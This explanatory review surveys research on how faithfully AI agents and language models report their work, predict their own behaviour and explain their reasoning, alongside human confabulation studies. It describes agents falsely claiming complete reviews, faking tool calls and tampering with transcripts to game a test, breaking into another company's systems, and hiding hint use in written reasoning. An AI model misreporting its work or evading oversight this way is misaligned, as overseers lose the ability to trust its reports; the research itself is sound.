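Requiring subagents made the reviews better and reduced the total number of misleading reports. But when a review was still incomplete, the main agent was even less likely to tell the user, possibly because it relies on the subagents' reports. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Using a more capable model from the same company did not make reports on incomplete reviews more honest either.

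### Attaching the evidence

Yang and colleagues propose that agents tie each important claim in a report to its evidence. The agent would state which version of the work the claim refers to, the conditions under which it checked the claim, the record that supports it and anything still unchecked. In one of their cases, an agent tested whether a plugin started correctly by using a stand-in for the real program. The test succeeded in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung the next time the user tried it. Under the proposal, the agent would have reported the successful test and added that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program.

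The program that runs the agent could write part of such a report without the model. It already records each file the agent opens, so it could print "opened 41 of 100 files" above the model's summary. This line would have exposed one of the false claims in OverclaimBench, where Claude Fable 5 said it had read the full source code of a billing service but missed all four planted defects.

Logs can show that an action took place, but often not that it achieved its purpose. They are an independent check only if the agent can't write to them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. Some expected the scoring program to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways to tamper with them. According to Smyth and colleagues, METR's investigation found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

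Yang and colleagues have not tested whether users make better decisions with such reports. A long list of evidence might go unread, as the transcripts do now. The researchers suggest that reviewers concentrate on the claims that determine what they will accept, publish or build on.

### Having another program check the report

Yang and colleagues also built an automatic checker called FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. It lists the checkable claims in a report, looks for the four categories of error and compares each claim with the records. They tested it against the same model with only a short request to find unfaithful claims:

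| | FaithDetector | Short request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims that it flagged | 87% | 60% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful | 91% | 79% |
| Unflagged claims that were faithful | 97% | 90% |

About 80% of the claims were faithful, so a user's confidence in a claim rises from about 80% to 97% when FaithDetector doesn't flag it. But reports contain several claims. If a report contains six and FaithDetector flags none, the probability that at least one is unfaithful could still be as high as 20%.

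FaithDetector made some errors by requiring too much evidence. One agent reported that installing packages had created a file. The file had not existed before, and the installation had succeeded, so the researchers accepted the claim. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not looked in the folder afterwards.

The test measures agreement with the researchers' own labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that those labels may share errors with the detector. All the reports came from public projects, so the results may differ inside companies. The comparison doesn't show whether the four categories caused the difference in results, because FaithDetector's instructions were also more detailed in other ways.

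A checker like this could also score reports during training, but the agent might then learn to write misleading reports that still score well. Penalising only false claims would let an agent avoid every penalty by reporting almost nothing. Grok-4.6 already makes few false claims while leaving most gaps unmentioned. Yang and colleagues suggest testing any scoring method on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. All three should get the same credit for the work, but only the accurate one should get full credit as a report.

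### Rewarding admissions

Developers can also train models to admit failure. Smyth and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave o3 impossible tasks and rewarded it for honestly reporting that they were impossible. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench, which came out after this work, still claimed full coverage in 48.4% of their incomplete reviews, and 93.6% of their reports on those reviews were misleading.

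The training may still have had an effect, since nobody tested the same models without it. It may have helped mainly with the kind of task it used. An agent that can't finish because a necessary file is missing gets an error it can report, but when an agent could read all 240 proofs and stops early, nothing in its transcript marks the point where it failed.

OpenAI has also experimented with asking the model for a separate report, which it calls a confession. After giving its answer, the model has to state whether it broke any instructions or took shortcuts. During training, the reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and has no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that skipped half of the files can still be rewarded for a convincing answer, but admitting afterwards that it skipped them doesn't reduce that reward.

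Confessions remove one reason for hiding a failure, but the grader still has to work out which confessions are honest. It can check the transcript to see whether an agent left files unopened. If an agent claims that its code handles every case, the grader may have to find the bug before it can tell whether the confession left something out. A model may also fail to confess a problem because it has wrongly treated its work as finished.

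OverclaimBench does not show whether confessions would help, because Smyth and colleagues did not question the agents afterwards, to keep the tasks realistic. Asking for a confession at the end of each run would test this fairly directly. The transcripts already show which files each agent opened, so researchers could count how many of the 409 false claims the agents would take back.

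## Language models' predictions of their own behaviour and success

A coding agent's final report describes work it has already done, but developers also want to predict how a model will behave, for example whether it will lie under pressure or abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Testing a model on long tasks that involve many tools and people is expensive, so asking the model instead is appealing.

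A model can correctly predict its own behaviour using only general knowledge of AI assistants. Suppose a model predicts that it will sometimes give in to users who push back, and tests confirm this. Other AI assistants do the same, so the model could have based its prediction on text about them. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), which introduces a set of tests for such predictions, counts every prediction that matches the behaviour as a success. It acknowledges that a match could come from access to internal states, clues in the prompt or general knowledge of language models, and that its tests don't distinguish between these sources.

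Privileged access is knowledge of oneself that an outside observer with the same information would lack. Researchers can show that a model has it only by comparing the model with such an observer.

### Another model as the observer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, used a second language model as the observer. They gave a model a prompt and asked about a property of the response it would give, such as the second character or whether the response would be an even number. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They then ran the prompt separately to see the actual response.

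Before fine-tuning (further training), the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new kinds of prompt.

| Model whose responses were predicted | Correct predictions by the model itself | Correct predictions by the other model |
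|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in capability can't explain the result. More training would probably not have closed the gap, because when Binder and colleagues varied the number of training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

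Further fine-tuning on 1,000 responses from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed the behaviour of the trained GPT-4o. This fine-tuning included no new examples of predictions. GPT-4o's predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorised facts about itself, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

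Models' advantage in predicting their own behaviour disappeared in the cases where it would be most useful. They could not predict the length of a long response or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by internally simulating its answer, which may only work for short answers. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own reaction correctly in 74.5% of cases, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's in 76.5%. Where models did have an advantage, a developer could get the same information by running the prompt.

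### The same question about AI agents in general

Developers mostly want to know about tendencies, such as how often a model gives in across hundreds of conversations. Blandfort and Pawar studied models' predictions of these tendencies with nine sets of tests, covering sycophancy (going along with users who are wrong), demographic bias, lying under pressure, misuse of tools and other behaviour. They tested six smaller models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each leading model with and without written reasoning and counted the two versions separately, for a total of 12 entries.

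In the sycophancy test, a model answers multiple-choice questions on a subject such as chemistry, and a user then insists that a different option is correct. The measured rate is the share of its correct answers that the model then changes. A model that changes its correct answers more often on law than on chemistry should predict a higher rate for law. Blandfort and Pawar calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates across the subjects, did the same for the other tests, and averaged the correlations over all models and tests.

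| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | +0.16 |
| The model on itself, with its measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with the same measured rates | +0.28 |
| The model on itself, with the exact test questions | +0.24 |
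| The model on AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | +0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, with the exact test questions | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Seeing the exact questions improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself gave no better results than asking it about AI agents in general. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could easily be chance. Comparing a single model's result with the +0.35 figure is somewhat unfair, because that figure comes from averaging several models' answers, which removes noise. A fairer comparison uses only a single model's answers, which, with the exact questions, correlated +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models.

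Llama 3.3 70B predicted its own sycophancy poorly. When asked how often it would give in, it answered 0% for every subject, so its answers did not show where it was more likely to do so. When it saw the exact questions, its predictions correlated at +0.20 with its behaviour. The average behaviour of the other models was a better predictor, with a correlation of +0.37, and required no input from Llama.

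The leading models' self-reports were not noticeably more accurate than those of the smaller models. On the four tests suited to this comparison, the leading models' correlation was 0.02 higher, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so they could still be modestly better.

### How good a prediction could have been

Low correlations can also result from noisy measurements. If a model gives in to 30% of objections in the long run, a 20-question test will often show a rate of 20% or 40% by chance. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the correlation that perfect predictions would have with the measured rates. As with supervisors' ratings of workers, this ceiling is the square root of the measure's reliability. If the ceiling is .80, a correlation of .40 is halfway to it.

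The researchers left out cases where the reliability was below .5 or the behaviour never varied. In the remaining cases, self-predictions with the exact questions typically reached 27% of the ceiling, while predictions from other models' behaviour reached 69%. Noise therefore explains only a small part of why the self-reports were weak.

A model also can't show self-knowledge where all models behave alike. To estimate how much of the measurable variation was specific to one model, Blandfort and Pawar calculated

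specific share = 1 − (r_others / ceiling)²

where r_others is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others. If r_others is .72 and the ceiling is .90, the specific share is 1 − .80², or .36. It was only about .04 for a test of factual knowledge, because models find the same subjects hard. For a test in which the model plays an airline's service agent and customers press it to break the rules, it was about .97.

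The airline test therefore gave models the best chance to show self-knowledge. Their self-reports correlated +0.01 with their behaviour, or +0.11 when they had seen the exact tasks. But the test had only seven conditions, and the models saw only the start of a long conversation, whose end a person might also find hard to predict.

The results may show a trace of self-knowledge. After the researchers removed what other models' behaviour could predict, self-predictions made with the exact questions still correlated with behaviour at +0.12, mainly in the tests for sycophancy and demographic bias. This correlation could also come from skill at judging the questions, if the other models lack that skill.

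### The flattering shift

Models made more favourable predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description predicted rates that were 0.15 lower on average for themselves, for example 20% rather than 35%. The difference was 0.09 when they were given the exact questions. On the knowledge test, where a high score is desirable, they predicted higher scores for themselves.

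A well-behaved model should predict less misbehaviour for itself than for others, so the shift alone does not show that the models were wrong. But over all nine tests, self-reports from a description averaged 0.19 below the measured rates, compared with 0.07 below for answers to the general question. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison of the two questions after seeing the test results, so it is less reliable than their planned analyses.

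Asking models about AI agents in general, rather than about themselves, mainly corrects a tendency to understate harm that would otherwise add up over many answers. It does not make each answer more accurate. Across all tests, the typical error was about the same for both questions (0.27 for the general question and 0.25 for self-reports). On a test of whether models exploit flawed scoring rules, predictions about AI agents in general were 0.31 too high, while self-reports were nearly right on average.

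Models could know their tendencies and withhold them. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a survey method in which respondents say only how many behaviours on a list apply to them, so they never have to admit to a particular one. On the four tests where the researchers used this method, the six smaller models' answers had an average correlation of 0.00 with their behaviour. The method therefore revealed no hidden knowledge, though the models could have misreported the counts as well.

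### Training a model on its own record

If models can't report their tendencies accurately, a developer could measure those tendencies and train the models to report them. But the same parameters produce both the report and the behaviour, so training the report may also change the behaviour. Suppose a model gives in to 30% of objections and its developer trains it to answer "30%". After training, the model may give in to 40%, which would make its answer wrong. The developer could measure again and train it to say "40%", but that might change the behaviour once more.

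Blandfort and Pawar found such changes when they fine-tuned four models on their own answers to yes-or-no questions about many kinds of behaviour. They tested how well each model predicted its tendency to say yes regardless of how the question was worded. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated more strongly with the original model's behaviour (.95) than with its own (.85). Llama 3.3 70B changed the most, and its predictions correlated more strongly with its new behaviour (.93) than with its old behaviour (.74). Trained models therefore do not always describe their old behaviour, but the only way to tell how well they describe their current behaviour is to measure it again.

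Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the kind of training that Binder and colleagues had used. The training raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in predicting properties of single responses from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between the model's reports of its general tendencies and its behaviour barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. They suggest that a model has information about its next response while computing it, but that no single computation represents a rate across hundreds of conversations. They have not tested this explanation, but it would account for both sets of results.

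### Personality questionnaires

Researchers also give language models personality questionnaires and use the answers to compare models. Many of these questionnaires were written for people, for instance to measure "Big Five" traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. If a model's answers don't match its behaviour, the reason might be that human traits describe models poorly.

For this reason, Contreras wrote new statements about habits such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The mismatch remained. The correlation between the 25 models' self-descriptions and human ratings averaged .09. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less cautious than the average model, but the raters found it much more cautious. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less cautious than average, but the raters placed it slightly above average.

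Wordiness was the partial exception, with a correlation of .40 that could still have been due to chance. Self-reported wordiness correlated .35 with how often a model offered further help without being asked, but only .12 with the number of words per response. The statements about wordiness dealt largely with such offers, introductions and disclaimers, so models may have some idea of how many of these extras they add, but the result does not show that they know how long their answers are.

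Using AI judges instead of people could have made some self-descriptions look valid. For responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), models' self-descriptions correlated .53 with ratings by three language models but only .18 with ratings by people. The self-descriptions and the AI ratings may both reflect a shared idea of what a responsive assistant is like. Contreras calls this evidence only suggestive because, with 25 models, a simpler explanation also fits.

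A model's broad statement about itself can also fail to match its behaviour because the test situation differs from the one the statement describes. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reduced this problem by basing its scenarios on the questionnaire's statements. Models' self-reports still often failed to predict how the models ranked on a trait.

### Reports and behaviour in the same conversation

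Models' self-reports match their behaviour much better when they answer specific questions and then act in the same conversation. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 11 models on four tasks. Their questionnaire used statements such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully", which are more specific than a Big Five questionnaire's questions about whether someone is cautious in general.

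They ran each model about 54 times with different settings and instructions, and calculated whether its behaviour varied along with its answers. This differs from the comparison between models that Contreras made. Big Five answers hardly predicted behaviour at all, even in the same conversation. The specific questions did better:

| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
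|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Without the implicit bias task, the average in the same conversation was +0.40, which is similar to the relation between people's intentions and their behaviour. But a model's questionnaire answers remain in the text it works from, so it may act consistently with what it has just written. The questions may also influence the model, because they asked it to evaluate a particular way of behaving.

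The sycophancy results fit the priming explanation. The models gave similar self-reports whether or not the task followed in the same conversation (a correlation of +0.59), but their behaviour in the two settings was unrelated (−0.02) because the questionnaire had changed it. On honesty, much of the agreement between self-reports and behaviour remained when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, so priming can't explain all of it. Kocielnik and colleagues think training may have shaped both the self-reports and the behaviour on honesty.

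In tests of implicit bias, stronger self-reported intentions to sort words without bias went with more stereotyped answers from the models. Because this relation was stable, a researcher could use the reports to predict bias, but would first have to measure the models' behaviour to learn the direction of the relation.

Models also differed greatly. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an average correlation of +0.75 in the same conversation and +0.65 in separate ones, while Qwen 235B fell from +0.72 to −0.14. Only two of the 11 models still had a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Asking a model to state its intentions before a task may therefore make it more likely to follow them in that conversation. For a developer who questions a model once and then releases it to the public, the correlation in separate conversations is the relevant one.

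### What a stated confidence can get right

Predictions of success are easier to check than predictions of character, because each answer or task turns out right or wrong. Suppose a model answers ten questions and states its confidence in each:

| Stated confidence | Questions | Correct answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 (80%) | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 (40%) | 20 points |

Calibration error is the average difference between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, weighted by the number of questions in each group. Here it is 15 points.

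Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The six right and four wrong answers form 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer does in 2, and they tie in 10. The discrimination is therefore (12 + 5) / 24, or .71, where .50 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

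If the model's confidence had been 80% instead of 90% and 40% instead of 60%, its calibration error would be zero and its discrimination would still be .71. If its confidence had been 60% every time, its calibration error would also be zero, but its discrimination would be .50. A user with enough past results can correct poor calibration with a simple formula, but no such formula can help if the model's confidence is the same for failures as for successes.

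### Whether models know what they know

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models estimate the probability that they knew the answer to a question before answering it. The models could predict to some extent which questions they would get right. According to Binder and colleagues, the study also tested whether models could predict their own knowledge better than another model could, and the results were mixed but mostly positive.

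Later evidence suggests that models rely more on general knowledge than on self-knowledge to predict their own success. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether its own and the other's answers to exam questions would be correct. When the models saw only the questions, each predicted its own results about as well as the other model did. When they also saw the answers, Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the correct answers.

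Language models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so a model that judges a question to be hard for itself will often be right about another model too. As a result, two models could appear equally good at predicting whether one of them will answer correctly, even if each had some private knowledge of itself. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) therefore examines questions on which models' results differ, because shared difficulty can't predict which model will succeed on them.

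A user who only wants to know whether to trust an answer may not care where the model's confidence comes from. If a model estimates a 40% chance of being correct because the question would be hard for any model, the estimate is still a useful warning. But in that case another model could produce the same estimate, and a more capable one might produce a better one.

### Learning from failure

A model that can predict its own failures could decline a task before wasting money or doing damage. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most could tell the tasks they would solve from those they would fail better than chance. Newer Claude models did better than older ones on both measures, but the GPT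 and Llama models showed no such trend.

In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row. The model gained $1 if it succeeded at a contract it had accepted and lost $1 if it failed. The researchers chose the contracts so that the model could fulfil about half of them, and told it the outcome of each one it accepted. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth round, and its profits rose.

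Sonnet's profits rose although it had not become better at telling which contracts it could fulfil. Suppose a model can fulfil 50 of 100 contracts, and earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. If it accepts all of them, it earns nothing. If it accepts only the 50 it is most confident about, and 30 of those succeed, it earns $10. The model could have ranked the contracts this way from the start, but it accepted them all because it overestimated its chances of success.

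The models' choices were roughly the ones that would make sense if their stated confidence were accurate. This is some evidence that their stated confidence is related to whatever determines their decisions. But even after repeated failures, every model predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

### Confidence before, during and after a task

In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models fix problems in real software and asked after every step how confident they were of success. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Although the models could learn more about the task as they went, only four of the ten were significantly better at telling success from failure after submitting their work than after the first step. Models that reasoned in writing did no better than the others.

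In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 harder software tasks. One run of a model wrote the solution, and other runs of the same model estimated the chance of success. Some of the estimating runs saw only the task and the existing code, while others also saw the finished solution. None could run tests.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | Discrimination before the work | Discrimination after the work |
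|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | .62 | .58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | .53 | .51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | .64 | .55 |

All three models were slightly better at telling success from failure when they saw only the task and the existing code than when they saw the finished solution. With 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance, but the solution clearly helped the models less than one would expect. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a model shown a solution judges how plausible it looks, whereas a model shown only the task has to consider the task's difficulty. In one case, a run given only the task predicted a 45% chance of success because the right setting for a browser feature might be hard to find. A run given the finished solution predicted 82%, but the solution failed.

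Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% three quarters of the way through, but it fell about as much on tasks that the agent went on to solve. A user who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have cancelled many tasks that it would have solved.

The reviewers lacked some of the information the agent had while working, so their estimates are not quite the agent's own reports. Newer models have also been released since. A later model that solves 70% of such tasks and still predicts 75% would look much better calibrated without being any better at spotting its failures.

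The overconfidence shrank when Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing model to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The calibration error fell from 42 to 30 points for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 24 for Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell about as much for successes (11 points) as for failures (12 points), and a formula fitted to its ordinary estimates reduced the error to about one point. The other two models' confidence fell more for failures than for successes, which may mean they got better at telling the two apart, but these differences could also be due to chance.

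Developers can also train an agent to state its confidence by rewarding estimates that match its results. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports such training for a small model that played text-based games. The agent became better at predicting early on which tasks it would fail, and its success rate did not fall. It mostly did not become better at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would fail. For example, an agent that solves one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten could learn to state 90% and 10% confidence. A user could then decide which task to give it, but would still have to check the result to see whether that attempt had failed.

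## People's and models' explanations of their own decisions

An explanation of a decision is harder to check than a forecast of success, which can be compared with the result when the task ends. The decision itself doesn't show why someone made it. A manager who says she hired a candidate for his experience may be right, or she may have preferred him because he was good-looking or because she interviewed him last.

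Researchers can check people's explanations of their decisions by supplying a cause themselves. They change one thing that might affect a decision, such as the order of interviews, for a randomly chosen half of the participants. If the two halves decide differently, the order made a difference. They then ask participants for their reasons and check whether anyone mentions the order. A sincere-sounding explanation that does not name the real cause is called a confabulation. The method tests only the causes researchers think to vary, so someone who overlooks one cause may still be right about others.

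### Identical stockings and a job applicant

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports a series of small experiments that used this method. In the best known, 52 passers-by in a shop looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it could have mattered, almost everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may have followed a shopper's habit of looking at everything before deciding, which favours whatever they see last.

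In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. One pair, "ocean–moon", was meant to make them think of Tide when they later had to name a detergent. Such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers, saying instead, for example, that their mothers used Tide.

This design shows that the pairs had an effect but not which students they affected. If 20 of 100 students name Tide after learning the pair and 10 of 100 name it without having learned the pair, about ten of the 20 named it because of the pair. The other ten would have named it anyway, and "my mother uses it" may be the true reason for some of them. When the researchers asked about the pairs directly, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. For one word,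 the number of students who reported an effect was more than twice the number the pair had probably influenced.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a decision by judging what would plausibly cause it, not by remembering how they made it. If so, an outsider with the same general knowledge should guess the causes equally well. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows had women read a file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether the file described the applicant as attractive, mentioned excellent academic results or reported that she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file estimated how such details would influence people.

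| Quality rated | Correlation of participants' reports with the actual effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Likeability | −.31 | .89 |

Participants explained their ratings of intelligence very accurately, but observers were also very accurate, and their guesses correlated .98 with the actual effects. It is common knowledge that good academic results make a person seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct explanation is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Binder and colleagues later applied the same standard to models' predictions of their own behaviour.

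### Objections to the experiments

The correlations for the job applicant compare averages for only five items. If the spilled coffee made some participants like the applicant more and others like her less, each could have reported this correctly, but the average effect would be close to zero. Critics who reanalysed the data found evidence that participants had some access to their own reasons.

Nisbett and Wilson conceded other weaknesses. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look foolish. Participants may have been right that something else influenced them more than the cause the researchers had varied. The researchers had also deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, but they were poor judges of which situations those were, since most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect.

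*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that those who interpret the stocking study as evidence against introspection have misidentified what people introspect on. A shopper who says "this pair felt the softest" may be correctly reporting the thought that settled her choice. She doesn't know that she might have thought the same of any pair in that position, and she couldn't learn this by examining her thoughts, only by repeating the choice with the stockings in a different order.

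### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, found a way to catch people giving false explanations of their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After three of the choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

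Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting those who later claimed to have noticed raises the figure to 26% at most. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but they were no more likely to notice when the two faces looked very different. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

Some participants justified their choice with a feature that only the woman they had rejected had, so it can't have been their reason. A few explanations still fitted the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her for her smile. Raters who didn't know which choices had been swapped found the explanations for swapped and ordinary choices equally detailed, emotional and confident, so a listener can't recognise a confabulation by how convincing it sounds.

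Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were too polite to mention them. The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) let shoppers compare two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the containers before asking them to explain their choice. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the switch was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

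The experiment by Johansson and colleagues doesn't establish the radical conclusion they mention, that ordinary explanations are confabulations too because they sound the same as confabulated ones. Someone just given false evidence about what she chose may reasonably trust the photograph in her hand over a fading memory. When the photograph is the right one, she could be remembering her reason or working it out from the picture, and she would probably say much the same in either case.

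### Thinking aloud

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson that the accuracy of a report depends on when and how researchers ask for it. According to their theory, people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory. It may be gone within seconds, and then they have to retrieve it from long-term memory or infer it. Researchers should therefore ask people to think aloud while they work, or ask about a particular attempt immediately after it. People asked a general question such as "why did you do that?" may make up an explanation.

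Ericsson and Simon cite several experiments in which statements made during a task matched what people did. In one, participants stated a rule for sorting each card before placing it. Their placements matched the stated rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This doesn't show that the rule caused the placements. Announcing a rule may commit a person to following it, much as answering a questionnaire changed how some models behaved in the study by Kocielnik and colleagues.

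They also reinterpreted a 1931 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson had used as evidence. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. As a hint, the experimenter set a cord in motion, apparently by accident. Participants who said the solution had come to them in a single step did not mention the hint, but everyone who described more than one step did.

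In Ericsson and Simon's view, participants could not answer most of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments from memory. A shopper who chose a pair of stockings without thinking about its position has no such thought to recall. Participants in one group also cannot remember why they behaved differently from another group, because they never made that comparison.

The two theories agree more than they seem to. Ericsson and Simon accept that spoken thoughts are incomplete, because people perform practised steps without noticing them and tend to fall silent when a task becomes difficult. They quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of spoken thoughts is relatively reliable "only for what it positively contains". A chess player who says "if I move the knight, I lose the bishop" has almost certainly considered losing the bishop, but time pressure may still have affected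 her even if she never mentions the clock.

### Hints in written reasoning

Many language models now write out a series of reasoning steps in ordinary language before they answer, similar to a person thinking aloud. Developers hope to find errors and dangerous plans by reading this chain of thought. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer.

Researchers test models' explanations of their decisions with the same method as Nisbett and Wilson, but with better control. They can give a model the same question with and without a hint, and the model will not remember the first attempt, as a shopper asked to choose between stockings twice would. If the answer changes to the one the hint suggested, the hint probably caused the change in that case.

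*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two earlier experiments of this kind. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing features to their prompts, such as a pattern in where the correct answers appeared in the worked examples, or an answer attributed to an expert. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but their written reasoning did not mention the features.

Chen and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. After training that rewarded exploiting hints, models used them more often but mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier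 tests in which models denied seeing a hint that had demonstrably affected their answers.

These rates determine how much a reader can learn when a model's reasoning does not mention using a hint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hint changes 40 of 100 answers, and that the reasoning mentions using the hint in 25% of those 40 cases and in none of the other 60. That leaves 90 cases with no mention, and the hint changed the answer in 30 of them. The lack of a mention therefore lowers the probability that the hint changed the answer only from 40% to 33%. If the reasoning mentioned using the hint in 90% of the cases where it changed the answer, the probability would fall to 6%.

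### Results for newer models

Young repeated Chen and colleagues' experiment with 12 open-weight models, some released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Five of the hints added text and changed 10,276 answers to the suggested one. The sixth only reordered the options and rarely had this effect. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the written reasoning relied on the hint.

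By this standard, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, with a range from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. A second method searched the reasoning for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models. It gave an average of 82.6% and ranked the hints differently:

| Content of the hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
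|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The results for the professor's opinion depend heavily on what counts as an admission. The keyword search counted any statement that the professor favoured an answer, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor. If a model wrote "the professor says C, but I should check", then constructed an argument and arrived at C, the keyword search would count this as an admission, but Claude might not.

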